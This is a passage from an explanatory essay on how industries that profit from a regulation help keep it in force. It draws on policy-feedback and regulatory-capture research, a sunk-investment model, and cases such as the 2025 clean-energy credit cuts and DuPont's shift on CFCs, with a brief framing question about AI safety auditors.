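# How industries that depend on a regulation help keep it in force, and whether AI auditors could do so for safety rules

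## How a regulation can create its own defenders

Regulations, such as rules on how a factory gets rid of its waste, impose costs on those who have to obey them, but they also bring income, customers or influence to other people. A regulatory constituency consists of the firms, professions and advocacy groups whose income, market position or influence depends on a rule and who act to keep it. Scholars have studied such groups for about ninety years, mostly in connection with tariffs, pensions, transport and pollution. The question of whether one could form has lately come up for laws under which outside auditors would check the safety practices of AI companies.

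Many safety and environmental rules last for decades, even though they ought to be fragile. Legislatures often pass them after something has gone wrong, while the public is watching, and then attention moves elsewhere. Firms still have to pay for the rule every year, so they keep lobbying against it, while each person it protects gains a little and mostly does not notice. This imbalance should eventually defeat such rules, and plenty do lose. Public goodwill cannot be the whole explanation for why the others last, because it fades.

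### Who has a reason to defend a rule

The clearest case is a company whose product the rule requires people to buy. Manufacturers of child car seats have an interest in laws that require parents to use the seats. Other businesses sell compliance services such as inspection, testing, certification, auditing and advice. An engineer who certifies lifts has steady work because office block owners may not run a lift without a current certificate.

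Firms that pay to comply with a regulation can also come to defend it. If a city stops requiring fire-suppression systems in kitchens, a restaurant that has already bought an expensive one gets no money back, and a new competitor could open without buying one. How much a firm wants to keep the rule depends on how much it has spent on compliance and what else it could do with the equipment.

Some defenders of a regulation don't sell anything. For example, a clean-water law may allow an anglers' club to sue a polluting factory. If the legislature repeals the law, the club loses that right and probably most of its leverage over the factory.

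Benefiting from a rule is not enough to make people defend it. All lift passengers benefit from rules that keep lifts safe, but they do not send lobbyists to hearings on lift certificates.

### New policies, new politics

The idea that a law can create its own supporters goes back at least to Schattschneider's *Politics, pressures and the tariff* (1935), a study of how Congress revised US import duties in 1929 and 1930. *The Quest for Durability*, the opening chapter of a book on European climate policy, takes its motto from him. He wrote that governments stimulate industries that depend on legislation for their existence, and that these industries become the "fighting legions behind the policy". Those who lose from the policy adapt, run out of means to keep fighting it, or go out of business, so opposition weakens as support grows. He summarized this as "new policies create a new politics",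 a phrase political scientists still repeat.

This is now called policy feedback, meaning the effect of an enacted policy on later politics, including on whether the policy survives. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, did much to popularize the concept. He distinguished between the resources and incentives a policy gives people and its effect on how they understand what government is doing. For a regulatory constituency, the resources and incentives matter more.

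Pierson reads the research as showing that interest groups often form after a policy and because of it. Union veterans of the American Civil War organized in earnest after Congress had begun to make their pensions more generous, and then demanded better ones. The retirees' lobby AARP grew partly by selling health insurance, at first because the elderly had little coverage and later to fill gaps in Medicare. The insurance gave people a private reason to join, and such incentives help large, scattered groups recruit people who would otherwise leave the work to others. In Sweden, the government put unions in charge of unemployment funds, which gave workers a reason to join. Union membership rose faster and settled at a higher level in countries with this design than in those without it.

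The Swedish example is the most relevant to regulation, because the government there gave a private body a job to do. Pierson also argues that governments that intervene in complicated matters often come to rely on a private group's information and skilled staff, which gives the group more bargaining power when it wants something. He expects feedback to matter most where few groups yet exist, because an organization with even a small head start tends to keep it. Setting up a rival is expensive, and people prefer to invest in the body that already works.

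A policy can also provoke organized opposition among those who bear its costs or dislike it, which political scientists call countermobilization. The American regulatory statutes of the early 1970s affected many industries, and Pierson cites David Vogel's finding that executives who had thought of themselves as steelmakers or grocers began to see a common interest as business. They founded or revived bodies such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. Civil War pensions mobilized both supporters and opponents by giving veterans a cause and giving reformers an example of corrupt patronage to campaign against.

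Hostile feedback may well be the normal kind for regulation. *The Quest for Durability* draws here on the political scientist Theodore Lowi's distinction between policies that distribute money and policies that regulate conduct. A pension concentrates benefits on people who know they receive them, while a typical regulation concentrates costs on a few firms and spreads its benefits thinly, sometimes over people not yet born. Research on feedback has dealt mostly with pensions and other welfare programmes, so its optimistic findings do not automatically apply to regulation. A rule that obliges firms to buy a product or hire an inspector has features of both of Lowi's types. Its suppliers enjoy a concentrated benefit, as pensioners do, but the money comes from an identifiable and well-organized group of firms that would like to stop paying.

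*The Quest for Durability* distinguishes a policy's effects from policy feedback. If a government adopts a policy and a new industry exists to serve it a year later, that industry is an effect of the policy. It becomes feedback only if the industry then influences the policy itself, for example by blocking a repeal or winning an extension. Counting the firms a rule has created therefore does little to show whether they protect it. Finding out requires following the rule through at least one later round of lawmaking, and the chapter cites work that puts the minimum period at ten years.

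Pierson wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how often feedback of this kind saves a rule, because the research consisted of persuasive illustrations. *The Quest for Durability* finds much the same weakness a quarter of a century later. Scholars tend to pick policies that lasted and trace them back to their origins, which makes the theory look better than it is because it leaves out policies that won enough support to pass and then collapsed.

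### The few against the many

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of how a small industry can prevail over a large public in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a rule moves ten million dollars a year from ten million households to ten firms, each household loses a dollar, which is too little to justify studying the legislation, while each firm gains a million, which is enough to justify hiring a lobbyist. Ten firms can also easily agree to hire one together.

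Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), built a theory of government on this asymmetry. He argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and officials run it mainly for the industries' benefit. He listed what an industry may want from the state: cash, barriers against new competitors, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and help in fixing prices. Cash is often the least attractive of these. For example, the quota on imported oil cost American consumers about five billion dollars a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been as happy with half that sum in cash, but they preferred the quota because newcomers to refining would have claimed a share of any subsidy.

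Stigler also looked for statistical evidence of these pressures. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, and railways wanted the limits low because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail shipment travelled farther (railways had less to fear from trucks on long hauls), and where roads were better. Together these three factors explained about half the variation among states in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is respectable evidence that organized interests influence the details of rules, but it falls well short of showing that industries generally acquire regulation.

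This argument underlies the idea of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the rules that govern it, or the agency that applies them, to its own advantage. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase appears nowhere in Stigler's article. Regulatory capture has since become a common objection to new regulation of all sorts, and the R Street Institute, an American think tank, now raises it against AI safety rules.

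Economists who admire Stigler concede that he went too far. One anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online magazine, lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, objects in ProMarket that industries often, perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, as they did with the labour laws of the 1930s and the social regulation of the 1970s. He says they become influential afterwards, because they learn to deal with the new institutions and do not want to waste that knowledge. Peltzman thinks economics still has no good theory of why regulations begin or end.

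Peltzman's own experience illustrates the difficulty. In 1970 and 1971 he served on a White House committee that wanted more competition in rail and truck freight. Truckers and their drivers' union, the Teamsters, lobbied hard for the existing controls. Shippers, who stood to gain from reform, barely lobbied at all, as Olson would have expected. The Republican leader in the House, Gerald Ford, told the committee that most members had some truckers and a Teamsters local in their districts, and the plan failed. Ford made the same reform a priority after he became president in 1974, and by around 1980 Congress had enacted every item on the committee's list. Peltzman attributes the reversal to inflation and the mounting public cost of bankrupt railways. This is one participant's recollection, but it counts against the view that a concentrated interest is enough to keep a regulation in force,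 because the truckers were as concentrated in 1980 as they had been in 1971.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Groups with a selfish interest in a law rarely argue for it in selfish terms, so idealists who support it are useful to them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Yandle describes joining a federal council in 1976 to review costly regulations. He expected to teach officials some economics, but many already knew it. He was more surprised that people from the regulated industries did not always oppose the rules, and occasionally feared that he would succeed in removing them.

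Yandle illustrated this with laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. The two groups don't need to like each other or even meet. His *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) argues that durable social regulation appears when both sorts of group demand it. The moral group provides a public justification and monitors enforcement at no charge to the commercial group, which supplies money.

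Yandle's favourite case is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to have scrubbers, expensive devices that clean exhaust gases, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the requirement, as did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because plants that had to have scrubbers anyway had much less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West. Protection of the northern spotted owl similarly benefited the timber company Weyerhaeuser. Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but the rules kept its competitors from logging more than five million acres of federal forest, and lumber prices soared. The company employed biologists to look for owl habitat on other people's land.

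The examples are good but hand-picked. Yandle remarks that once he has explained the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere, which should worry a sceptic. He does not count the alliances that had both moral and commercial supporters and still lost. His original article ends by admitting that the saloon is still open, "usually on Sundays, too", after a century or more of agitation.

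### Repeal, erosion and rules in name only

So far "survival" has meant several different things. Enactment is the vote that makes a rule law, and survival means that the rule remains law. Erosion happens when a rule that is still law is weakened by exemptions, higher thresholds, delays or lax enforcement. Enforcement is the daily work of making firms obey, and it depends more on inspectors, budgets and courts than on the law's wording.

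A law might require a yearly safety audit of every company with revenue above ten million dollars. Opponents could seek its repeal, but that takes a public vote and tends to attract press coverage. They could instead ask for a threshold of five hundred million, then for a two-year postponement, then for permission to file a self-signed form in place of the audit. A budget committee could meanwhile halve the number of inspectors. Hardly any company would then face an audit, even though the law was never repealed. A policy can also weaken without anyone deciding to change it. *The Quest for Durability* uses the term "drift" for cases where a policy stays fixed while the world around it changes, as when inflation reduces the value of a welfare payment that the legislature never adjusts. A fine set in dollars loses value in the same way.

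The chapter therefore looks at the durability of the instrument (the particular tax or rule), which can outlast its goal, and at the durability of the goal and the results.

Different defenders care about different parts of a regulation. In the imaginary audit law, the auditors would fight the higher threshold because it would cost them clients. They might happily accept a laxer audit standard if clients paid the same fee for less work. Yandle says his bootleggers want to limit competition and have no interest in how much people drink. A commercial group protects whatever part of a rule earns it money, and where that part differs from the rule's purpose, the group may keep the rule in force even as it stops achieving that purpose. An advocacy group with a right to sue has more reason to care about enforcement, though it has less money.

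### A rule can last without being good

How long a regulation lasts doesn't show whether it is good. *Protectionism Entrenched, 1890–1912* describes American import duties that looked politically secure after the tariff battles of 1888 and 1890. Their supporters sometimes claimed that the duties had made the United States an industrial nation, but the strength of the tariff lobby is no evidence for or against that claim. *The Quest for Durability* points out that long-lived policies in farming and transport have locked in pollution, and that reformers there face the problem of how to break up the constituencies that support such policies.

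The fact that somebody profits from a rule does not show that the rule is bad, either. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples of rules that may do good on balance and still favour big firms. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford it more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their compliance costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. A large drug company that defends the approval process may be protecting both patients and its own market share. Whatever the company's motives, judging whether the process is worth having requires comparing the harm it prevents with the cures it delays.

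## Why firms defend rules they have invested in, and when that fails

Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, suggest that people spend money in order to benefit from a policy, and that the policy is then worth more to them than it was before, so they fight harder for it. They argue that without some reason like this, the usual explanation that a policy lasts because its beneficiaries defend it is incomplete. Farmers organized well enough to keep a subsidy should also have been able to win it if it had never existed, so its earlier introduction would not explain why they have it today.

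### A model of policy persistence

Coate and Morris's model has one firm, two periods and two lines of business, A and B. The government can adopt a policy that makes B more profitable, such as a subsidy or a price control. The firm can switch lines in either period, but each switch costs it *s* for retooling or relocation. Even after paying *s*, the firm earns more in B with the policy in force and more in A without it.

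At the start of the second period, a politician decides whether the policy will apply, and the firm may promise him a contribution if he adopts it. He wants the money, but he also cares somewhat about the country's total wealth, which the policy reduces. He therefore requires a minimum contribution, which the firm pays only if the policy is worth more to it than that amount.

The policy is worth more to a firm that is already in B. Let *a* be the firm's profit in A, and *b* its profit in B with the policy in force. A firm in A has to spend *s* on switching to benefit from the policy, so it would pay at most *b* − *s* − *a* for it. A firm in B has already switched and would have to spend *s* again to return to A without the policy, so it would pay up to *b* + *s* − *a*, which is 2*s* more. The politician would also accept less from a firm in B, because adopting the policy then saves the cost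 of a move, whereas for a firm in A it causes one. Some politicians will therefore turn down an offer from a firm in A but accept one from the same firm in B.

The firm foresees this in the first period. For a certain range of values, it operates in B if the policy is already in force and in A if it is not. Within that range, the policy applies in the second period if and only if it applied in the first. The range narrows as switching gets cheaper, and if switching is free, the policy's status in the first period has no effect on the second. Coate and Morris conclude that policies should persist more where sunk investment is greater, but they do not test this against data.

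### The model in dollars

In a hypothetical example, a law requires factories to test their boilers every year, and a testing firm is considering buying equipment for $10 million. It could resell the equipment for $2 million. It expects the equipment to earn $3 million a year after running costs for five years and then wear out. Money that arrives later is worth less, so at a discount rate of 8 per cent those earnings are worth about $12 million today.

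Before the firm buys the equipment, the law is worth about $2 million to it ($12 million of income less the $10 million purchase price), so spending $5 million to lobby for the law would be foolish. After the purchase, the firm will earn $12 million if the law stays, but if the law goes it will have only second-hand machinery worth $2 million. The law is now worth about $10 million to the firm, which makes the same $5 million of lobbying well worth the money.

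The $8 million increase equals the part of the purchase price that the firm cannot recover. If it could resell the equipment for the full $10 million, the law would be worth no more to it after the purchase than before. The law would also be worth less to the firm if it had other customers. Suppose it could earn $2 million a year by testing ships' boilers, which no law requires. That work would be worth about $8 million over the five years, so the law would be worth only about $4 million. The law's value to the firm also falls as the equipment ages. After three years, the two remaining payments are worth a little over $5 million, so the firm has less to defend unless it has bought new equipment.

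The factories have more at stake than the testing firm, because their fees have to cover its running costs as well as its profit. If they pay $5 million a year, repeal would save them about $20 million over five years, twice what the firm would lose. A single company that paid all the fees could easily outspend the testing firm on lobbying. If the fees were split among 400 factory owners, each would save about $50,000, and most of them might leave the lobbying to others.

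### What the model assumes

In Coate and Morris's model, only the firm can lobby. They follow Olson in assuming that each citizen loses too little to organize, and they acknowledge that their theory "critically depends" on this. If citizens could compete for the politician's favour, no policy that reduced total wealth would survive in the model. This is a serious limitation in applying the model to regulation, because those who lose from a regulation are often companies that already employ lobbyists.

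The result requires a politician who cares about both total wealth and his own income. If he cared only about total wealth, he would never adopt the policy in the second period, while a politician interested only in his own income would always adopt it, regardless of what happened in the first. Coate and Morris also assume that his preferences do not depend on what happened earlier. They concede that voters who dislike the policy might elect someone whose support is harder to buy, which could undo the result.

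When several firms benefit from a policy, each may hope the others will pay for the lobbying. Coate and Morris show in an appendix that the firms may fail to save a policy even when it is worth more to them together than the politician's price for keeping it. They may also succeed, and the model doesn't determine which will happen. A trade association that collects dues from all the firms would help.

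The government might also drop the policy if it can support the firm with less waste by paying it directly. Something similar happens in disputes over deregulation, where, as the law and economics scholar McChesney notes, people argue heatedly about when to compensate firms for the extra costs they incurred under the old rules. Payment might be a good outcome for the firm, but it does nothing for the people the rule was protecting.

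The same mechanism can work against a policy. Coate and Morris consider a lender, such as the World Bank, that offers a country a loan on condition that it drops a wasteful policy for one period. The firm moves out of B during that period and afterwards no longer finds the policy worth lobbying for, so the policy does not return. By the same reasoning, opponents who cannot repeal a safety rule could gain a lot from suspending it for two years. Inspection firms would sell their equipment and let their staff go, and few might be left to lobby for the rule's return.

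### Which American reforms lasted

The political scientist Eric Patashnik has done much of the empirical work on this question. His *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows American reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, pollution control, welfare and government purchasing through the years after their enactment. The reforms were meant to benefit the general public, often at the expense of an organized group. Unlike studies that look only at policies that lasted, the book covers failures as well as successes.

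In a 2008 column, Kelman describes most of the reforms in Patashnik's book as weakened or more or less obliterated, though not necessarily by repeal. Patashnik calls one form of erosion "smothering", in which a reform stays on the books while later policies destroy its spirit. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 is an example. It closed many loopholes, but Congress kept its old procedures for passing tax bills, and lobbyists went back to work. George H. W. Bush, who was vice president when the act passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks as president.

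Airline deregulation did last. In 1978 Congress passed a law to abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had protected airlines from competition. Some of the carriers that had benefited most from the old system went bankrupt, and new airlines appeared. As Coate and Morris would expect, the industry invested in route networks that made sense only in a competitive market. But deregulation also removed the companies and the agency that would have campaigned to bring the old rules back, an effect their model does not include.

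Patashnik gives this second effect a lot of weight. He argues that the reforms that last destroy an existing policy subsystem, meaning the agencies, politicians and interest groups that dominated the field. The purchasing reforms of the 1990s did only part of this. They brought in new technology suppliers who supported them, and they eliminated a forum where losing bidders had contested government contracts. But the old interest groups survived, and members of Congress still had more to gain from exposing scandals than from defending flexible purchasing. Patashnik regrets that the reforms did not bankrupt the lawyers who handled bid protests. Kelman, who led the reforms in government, finds it hard to disagree with any sentence of the analysis, including its doubts about whether his own work will last.

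This is discouraging for safety regulation. A rule that requires companies to pay for inspections is not meant to bankrupt them, and it usually leaves them about as rich and well connected as before. The inspectors gain a reason to defend the rule, but the companies still have the motive and the means to attack it. Regulated companies are more likely to come to support a rule if they have had to make large one-off investments to comply with it. An annual fee does not have this effect, because repeal would save them next year's payment.

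### Why support may never form

Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) explains why many policies fail to create effective defenders. Sometimes each beneficiary gains too little. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was supposed to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, its sponsors widened it until 227 congressional districts were eligible, without increasing total funding. No city received enough to care much about the programme, and it was merged into another funding stream a few years later. An inspection mandate could lack defenders for the same reason if it spread a small amount of work over hundreds of firms whose main business was something else.

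Patashnik and Zelizer say that when a policy that helps everyone a little does gain support, this is typically because the policy has changed institutions or because it pays service providers who then want to protect their "spoils". A regulatory constituency of auditors or inspectors would form in the second way.

The timing of a policy's costs and benefits can also hurt it. In 1988 the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act expanded Medicare, the health insurance programme for the elderly, and charged beneficiaries for the expansion, with an extra premium of up to $800 for the richest. Congress repealed the act within about a year and a half. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Sustaining Health Care Reform* attributes the repeal to anger at having to pay immediately for benefits that would come later. Patashnik and Zelizer put more weight on opponents' false claim that every elderly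 person would owe the full $800. Both explanations are plausible, and a delay between payment and benefits would have made the false claim easier to believe.

Even a well-organized group with much at stake may need the state's help to keep a reform in force. After the American Civil War, Black citizens in the South won elections and built dense local organizations, and they had a great deal to lose from a return to white rule. Congress relied on the army and the federal courts to protect them. But the troops left, the courts ruled against them, and white southerners used violence and new laws to strip them of the vote. Patashnik and Zelizer call this the most tragic example of a reform that failed for lack of state authority.

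How often policies die depends on whether erosion counts as well as outright termination. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research by Berry, Burden and Howell that puts a federal spending programme's risk of termination at 1 per cent a year during its first ten years. At that rate, about nine in ten would survive the decade. This is consistent with *Reforms at Risk* if termination is rare and erosion is common. However, the figure covers spending programmes and may not hold for regulations. Berry, Burden and Howell also found that the risk rises when the sitting Congress has a different partisan make-up from the one that created the programme.

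### Policies that create their own opponents

Patashnik and Zelizer distinguish weak positive feedback, where no self-reinforcing support develops, from negative feedback, where a policy undermines itself. For negative feedback, they cite the political scientist R. Kent Weaver, whose work on public pensions describes how an ageing population can make a popular scheme so expensive that governments have to change it. This can happen even if pensioners remain as well organized as ever.

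The Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health insurance law, set minimum standards that led insurers to cancel the existing plans of millions of people, many of whom had heard Obama promise that they could keep them. The administration apologized and allowed the substandard plans to continue for another year. In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) use the act to argue that policy analysts usually ask only whether a proposal can pass, and should also check in advance whether it is likely to reinforce or undermine itself.

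Countermobilization differs from negative feedback in that people have to organize it. In his later book *Countermobilization*, Patashnik finds that such backlashes have become more frequent. They start when a group believes, rightly or wrongly, that it has something significant to lose. The constituency that a rule creates can itself provoke a backlash, since opponents may point to the fees it collects as proof that the rule is a racket.

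Political parties make this easier because they can organize the scattered payers whom Olson expected to stay quiet. Patashnik and Zelizer quote David Mayhew's description of a party as "an organization built exactly to generate messages and mobilize voters". In 2013 they thought the Affordable Care Act would most likely need a Democratic victory in 2016 to be secure. The Republicans won. The Senate narrowly failed to repeal the act in 2017, but later that year Congress cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero. Insurers had an interest in a rule that made people buy their product, and the people who paid were widely scattered. The rule lost its force anyway because one of the two parties had spent years campaigning against it.

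Spending on compliance does not reliably turn opponents into defenders. Patashnik and Zelizer studied the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after banks had already spent huge sums on legal compliance with it. In the first quarter of 2011, 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on the law. By September 2013, regulators had missed 61 per cent of the 280 rule-making deadlines that had passed. Republicans in Congress refused to give the agencies much more money, a way of weakening enforcement with little public notice. The banks seemed to prefer a diluted law to either full preservation or full repeal. It would relax the limits on their most profitable investments but keep enough supervision to give them cover. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion.

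### The clean-energy credits of 2025

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 looked like a good candidate for lasting support. It gave tax credits to wind and solar farms, to buyers of electric cars and to factories that made batteries and other equipment. Much of the investment that followed went to districts with Republican representatives, even though no Republican in Congress had voted for the act. Some research also justified optimism. Stuart Kasdin found that programmes can improve their odds of survival by working through the tax code, a finding he discussed in an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank.

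In March 2025, twenty-one House Republicans signed a letter defending the credits. In July, Congress passed a budget law that ended the credits for electric cars after September. To qualify for the credits, new wind and solar projects had to begin construction within a year or start operating by the end of 2027. Only two House Republicans voted against the final bill, so at least nineteen of the letter's signatories voted for it.

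This was a partial defeat for the credits' defenders. The House first voted to give projects just sixty days to begin construction, but after several Republican senators objected, the Senate extended that to a year. Nuclear power and carbon capture kept their credits, and large grid batteries got much more time than wind and solar. Without the investment in Republican districts, the cuts might have gone further.

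Coate and Morris's model helps explain why the investment did not protect the credits better. The act was less than three years old, and many of the factories were still planned or under construction. A company that has announced a factory but not built it has little sunk investment to lose. Wind farms already running could keep collecting production credits for ten years from the date they opened, because the cuts applied to new projects. The owners who had invested the most therefore had the least reason to worry about the cuts. Equipment makers had more to lose because they needed a steady supply of new projects.

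The original act also had other weaknesses of the kind Patashnik and Zelizer describe. It had passed on a party-line vote, and the opposing party then won control of Congress and the presidency. Patashnik and Zelizer also warn that voters often fail to notice benefits that arrive through tax credits. A worker at a battery factory, for example, may like the job without connecting it to the tax code.

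The credits were subsidies, however, and cutting them saved the Treasury hundreds of billions of dollars over ten years, which Republican leaders wanted in order to pay for tax cuts. Repealing a regulation that makes companies buy something, such as an inspection mandate, would save the companies money but give Congress little or nothing to spend. The budget procedure also allowed the Senate to pass the law by 51 votes to 50, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Senate rules generally keep provisions with no real budgetary purpose out of such laws, which gives mandates some protection, though it is far from complete. In the same law, Congress left federal fuel-economy standards in place but set the fines for carmakers that miss them at zero.

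### Six conditions for a lasting defence

The research suggests six conditions that make a regulatory constituency more likely to keep a rule in force. They come from different authors, and nobody has tested them together.

1. The defenders have a large sunk stake. This is Coate and Morris's condition. It concerns the money they could not recover after repeal, so a firm with plenty of other customers may have little to fight for, even if it earns a good deal from the rule.

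2. They have had time to build that stake. Patashnik and Zelizer stress how vulnerable a policy is while its benefits are still to come. Time can help the other side as well. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that AI companies are gaining political power as they grow, and that policymakers who wait to learn more may find the industry too strong to regulate.

3. They are organized. Olson explained why small groups manage this more easily than large ones, and Coate and Morris show how firms that leave the lobbying to each other can lose. Callander adds that an organized group's power depends on how many votes it can deliver, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it has and where its voters live.

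4. The people who pay are scattered or can pass on the cost. The first half is Olson's argument, which Coate and Morris turn into an assumption. The second half follows from it, because a company that can add the cost to its prices spreads it among customers who will hardly notice. A political party can still take up the payers' cause.

5. There is a court or legislature where the defenders can block repeal. Patashnik and Zelizer treat institutional support of this kind as a separate requirement from money and numbers. A Senate that needs 60 votes protects a rule much better than one that needs 51, and a hostile court can undo what the legislature has left alone.

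6. The defenders have credible allies. This is Yandle's point about bootleggers and Baptists. For an inspection firm, the allies might be accident victims, doctors or an environmental group.

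## Refrigerant makers and the phase-outs of CFCs and HFCs

Refrigerants are the fluids that fridges and air conditioners use to move heat. Since the 1980s governments have repeatedly made industry replace the most common ones, and the largest manufacturers have often supported this. Those manufacturers met most of the six conditions above, yet in 2026 they failed to stop the US government from postponing part of the latest replacement.

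American companies developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as a safe alternative to toxic refrigerants such as ammonia. Manufacturers also used CFCs in aerosol cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluid for electronics. In the upper atmosphere, CFCs release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Industry replaced them first with HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so manufacturers are now replacing them too, mostly with chemicals called HFOs.

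### How a phase-out works

A government adds up the production and imports of a chemical in some past period, and then permits a shrinking percentage of that baseline. Companies need allowances for whatever they produce or import, and can trade them with each other. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides the allowances according to past market share. A company that had a fifth of a 100-tonne market would get 12 tonnes of allowances when the cap was 60 per cent of the baseline, and 3 tonnes when the cap fell to 15 per cent.

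This arrangement suits established producers. Scarcity raises the price of what they still sell, and newcomers have to buy allowances that incumbents received based on their past production. This requirement is much like the barriers to entry that Stigler thought industries wanted from the state.

Governments can also restrict which refrigerants new equipment may use. They usually do this by capping global warming potential (GWP), the warming a kilogram of a gas causes relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. A GWP limit of 150 rules out gases about 150 or more times as potent as carbon dioxide. These equipment limits reduce demand for old refrigerants as allowances reduce the supply. If supply falls but shops keep installing machines that need the old gas, its price rises for everyone, including people who only want to repair an air conditioner.

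### How DuPont came to support limits on CFCs

In the mid-1970s DuPont, which sold CFCs as Freon, owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer. DuPont promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but it also campaigned against controls. It asked for a delay of two or three years while scientists investigated, and its spokesmen said that CFC-related industries employed 200,000 Americans.

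Many of DuPont's customers moved away from CFCs before the government acted. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would take CFCs out of its sprays, other consumer brands followed, and federal agencies then moved to end most aerosol uses. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that this left DuPont and other American producers with more capacity than demand, so they could not raise prices, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. European governments rejected the American approach, and producers there, such as ICI, kept their aerosol customers.

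In 1980 EPA proposed to extend the limits on CFCs to other uses. DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose the proposal. Regulation soon became less likely, because new studies lowered the estimates of ozone loss and the Reagan administration was reluctant to regulate. DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes. Its scientists had identified several, but some were too toxic and the rest cost too much to compete with CFCs.

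British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The following year two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, concluded that growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tested. Steed and the Alliance's director believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted first. In September 1986, after the Alliance announced that it had changed its position, DuPont came out in favour of international limits.

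DuPont still wanted to take 20 or 30 years to phase out CFCs, while EPA and environmental groups were pressing for a complete phase-out within ten. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that governments signed in September 1987, required only a 50% cut by 2000, and DuPont supported it. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont said it would stop making CFCs entirely. By 1991 its executives were urging EPA to speed up the timetable.

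### Profit, science and public pressure

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that commercial interest explains much of this. The two main CFCs earned thin margins, and large customers demanded big discounts. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Making the substitutes required sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in new plant, so few companies could compete. Customers could afford the higher price because refrigerant is a small part of a fridge's cost. But they would not pay it while cheap CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

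In Coate and Morris's model, a firm fights for a policy because it has already invested in it. DuPont, by contrast, began to support limits on CFCs before making most of its investment in substitutes. Most of the money it had already sunk was in CFC plants, but these no longer earned enough to justify a long fight against the limits.

Expiring patents probably do not explain why DuPont abandoned CFCs, though many people believe they do. Company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence on the decision. Their word alone would not settle the matter, but American patents lasted seventeen years at the time and DuPont had been selling Freon since the 1930s, so the original patents would have expired long before.

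DuPont said it had followed the science. One official told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects in the week of the 1988 decision. The timing of the announcement fits this account, and McFarland had sat on the panel whose findings prompted it. However, the company had already decided that its future lay in substitutes in 1986, when scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole. The new evidence in 1988 probably affected how quickly DuPont left CFCs more than its decision to leave.

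Mustafa Tolba, then head of the United Nations Environment Programme, credited a new era of environmental statesmanship. The political scientist Edward Parson, in his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives a large role to authoritative scientific assessments and to expert panels where industry engineers helped work out what could replace CFCs. Environmental critics emphasize that DuPont lobbied against controls and let its work on alternatives lapse in the twelve years before it changed its position.

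According to Maxwell and Briscoe, European producers had the same long-term interest in selling substitutes as DuPont, but they accepted limits later and more grudgingly. Unlike DuPont, they had not lost their aerosol customers. This suggests that the American restrictions on aerosols, which DuPont had opposed, made it easier for the company to accept the next round of regulation. Public pressure had made CFCs less profitable, and the prospect of more regulation made their future look worse. DuPont could switch to a profitable substitute, but it had known about possible substitutes since the late 1970s and had not pressed for a ban then.

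DuPont got only part of what it had hoped for. Before it could offer a replacement for its most profitable remaining CFCs, many of the electronics companies that bought them switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. Congress taxed the windfall profits that scarcity brought to CFC producers. It also set an eventual ban on the most widely used HCFC, although DuPont had planned to meet up to 40 per cent of future CFC demand with HCFCs and had argued against restricting them.

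The Protocol survived, and governments tightened it several times. A United Nations-backed assessment in 2022 projected that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by around 2040. This projected recovery is a strong argument for the treaty, regardless of who profited from it. DuPont's support was a less reliable guide to what should replace CFCs, since the company defended HCFCs, which still damaged ozone, and developed HFCs, which warm the climate.

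### Methyl bromide and the strawberry growers

Methyl bromide also destroys ozone, but its users had more to lose from a phase-out. Farmers injected it into the soil to kill worms, fungi and weeds before planting strawberries, tomatoes and peppers. Governments brought it under the Montreal Protocol in 1992 and later agreed that rich countries would phase it out by 2005. They exempted quarantine treatments and also allowed "critical uses" where no technically and economically feasible alternative existed.

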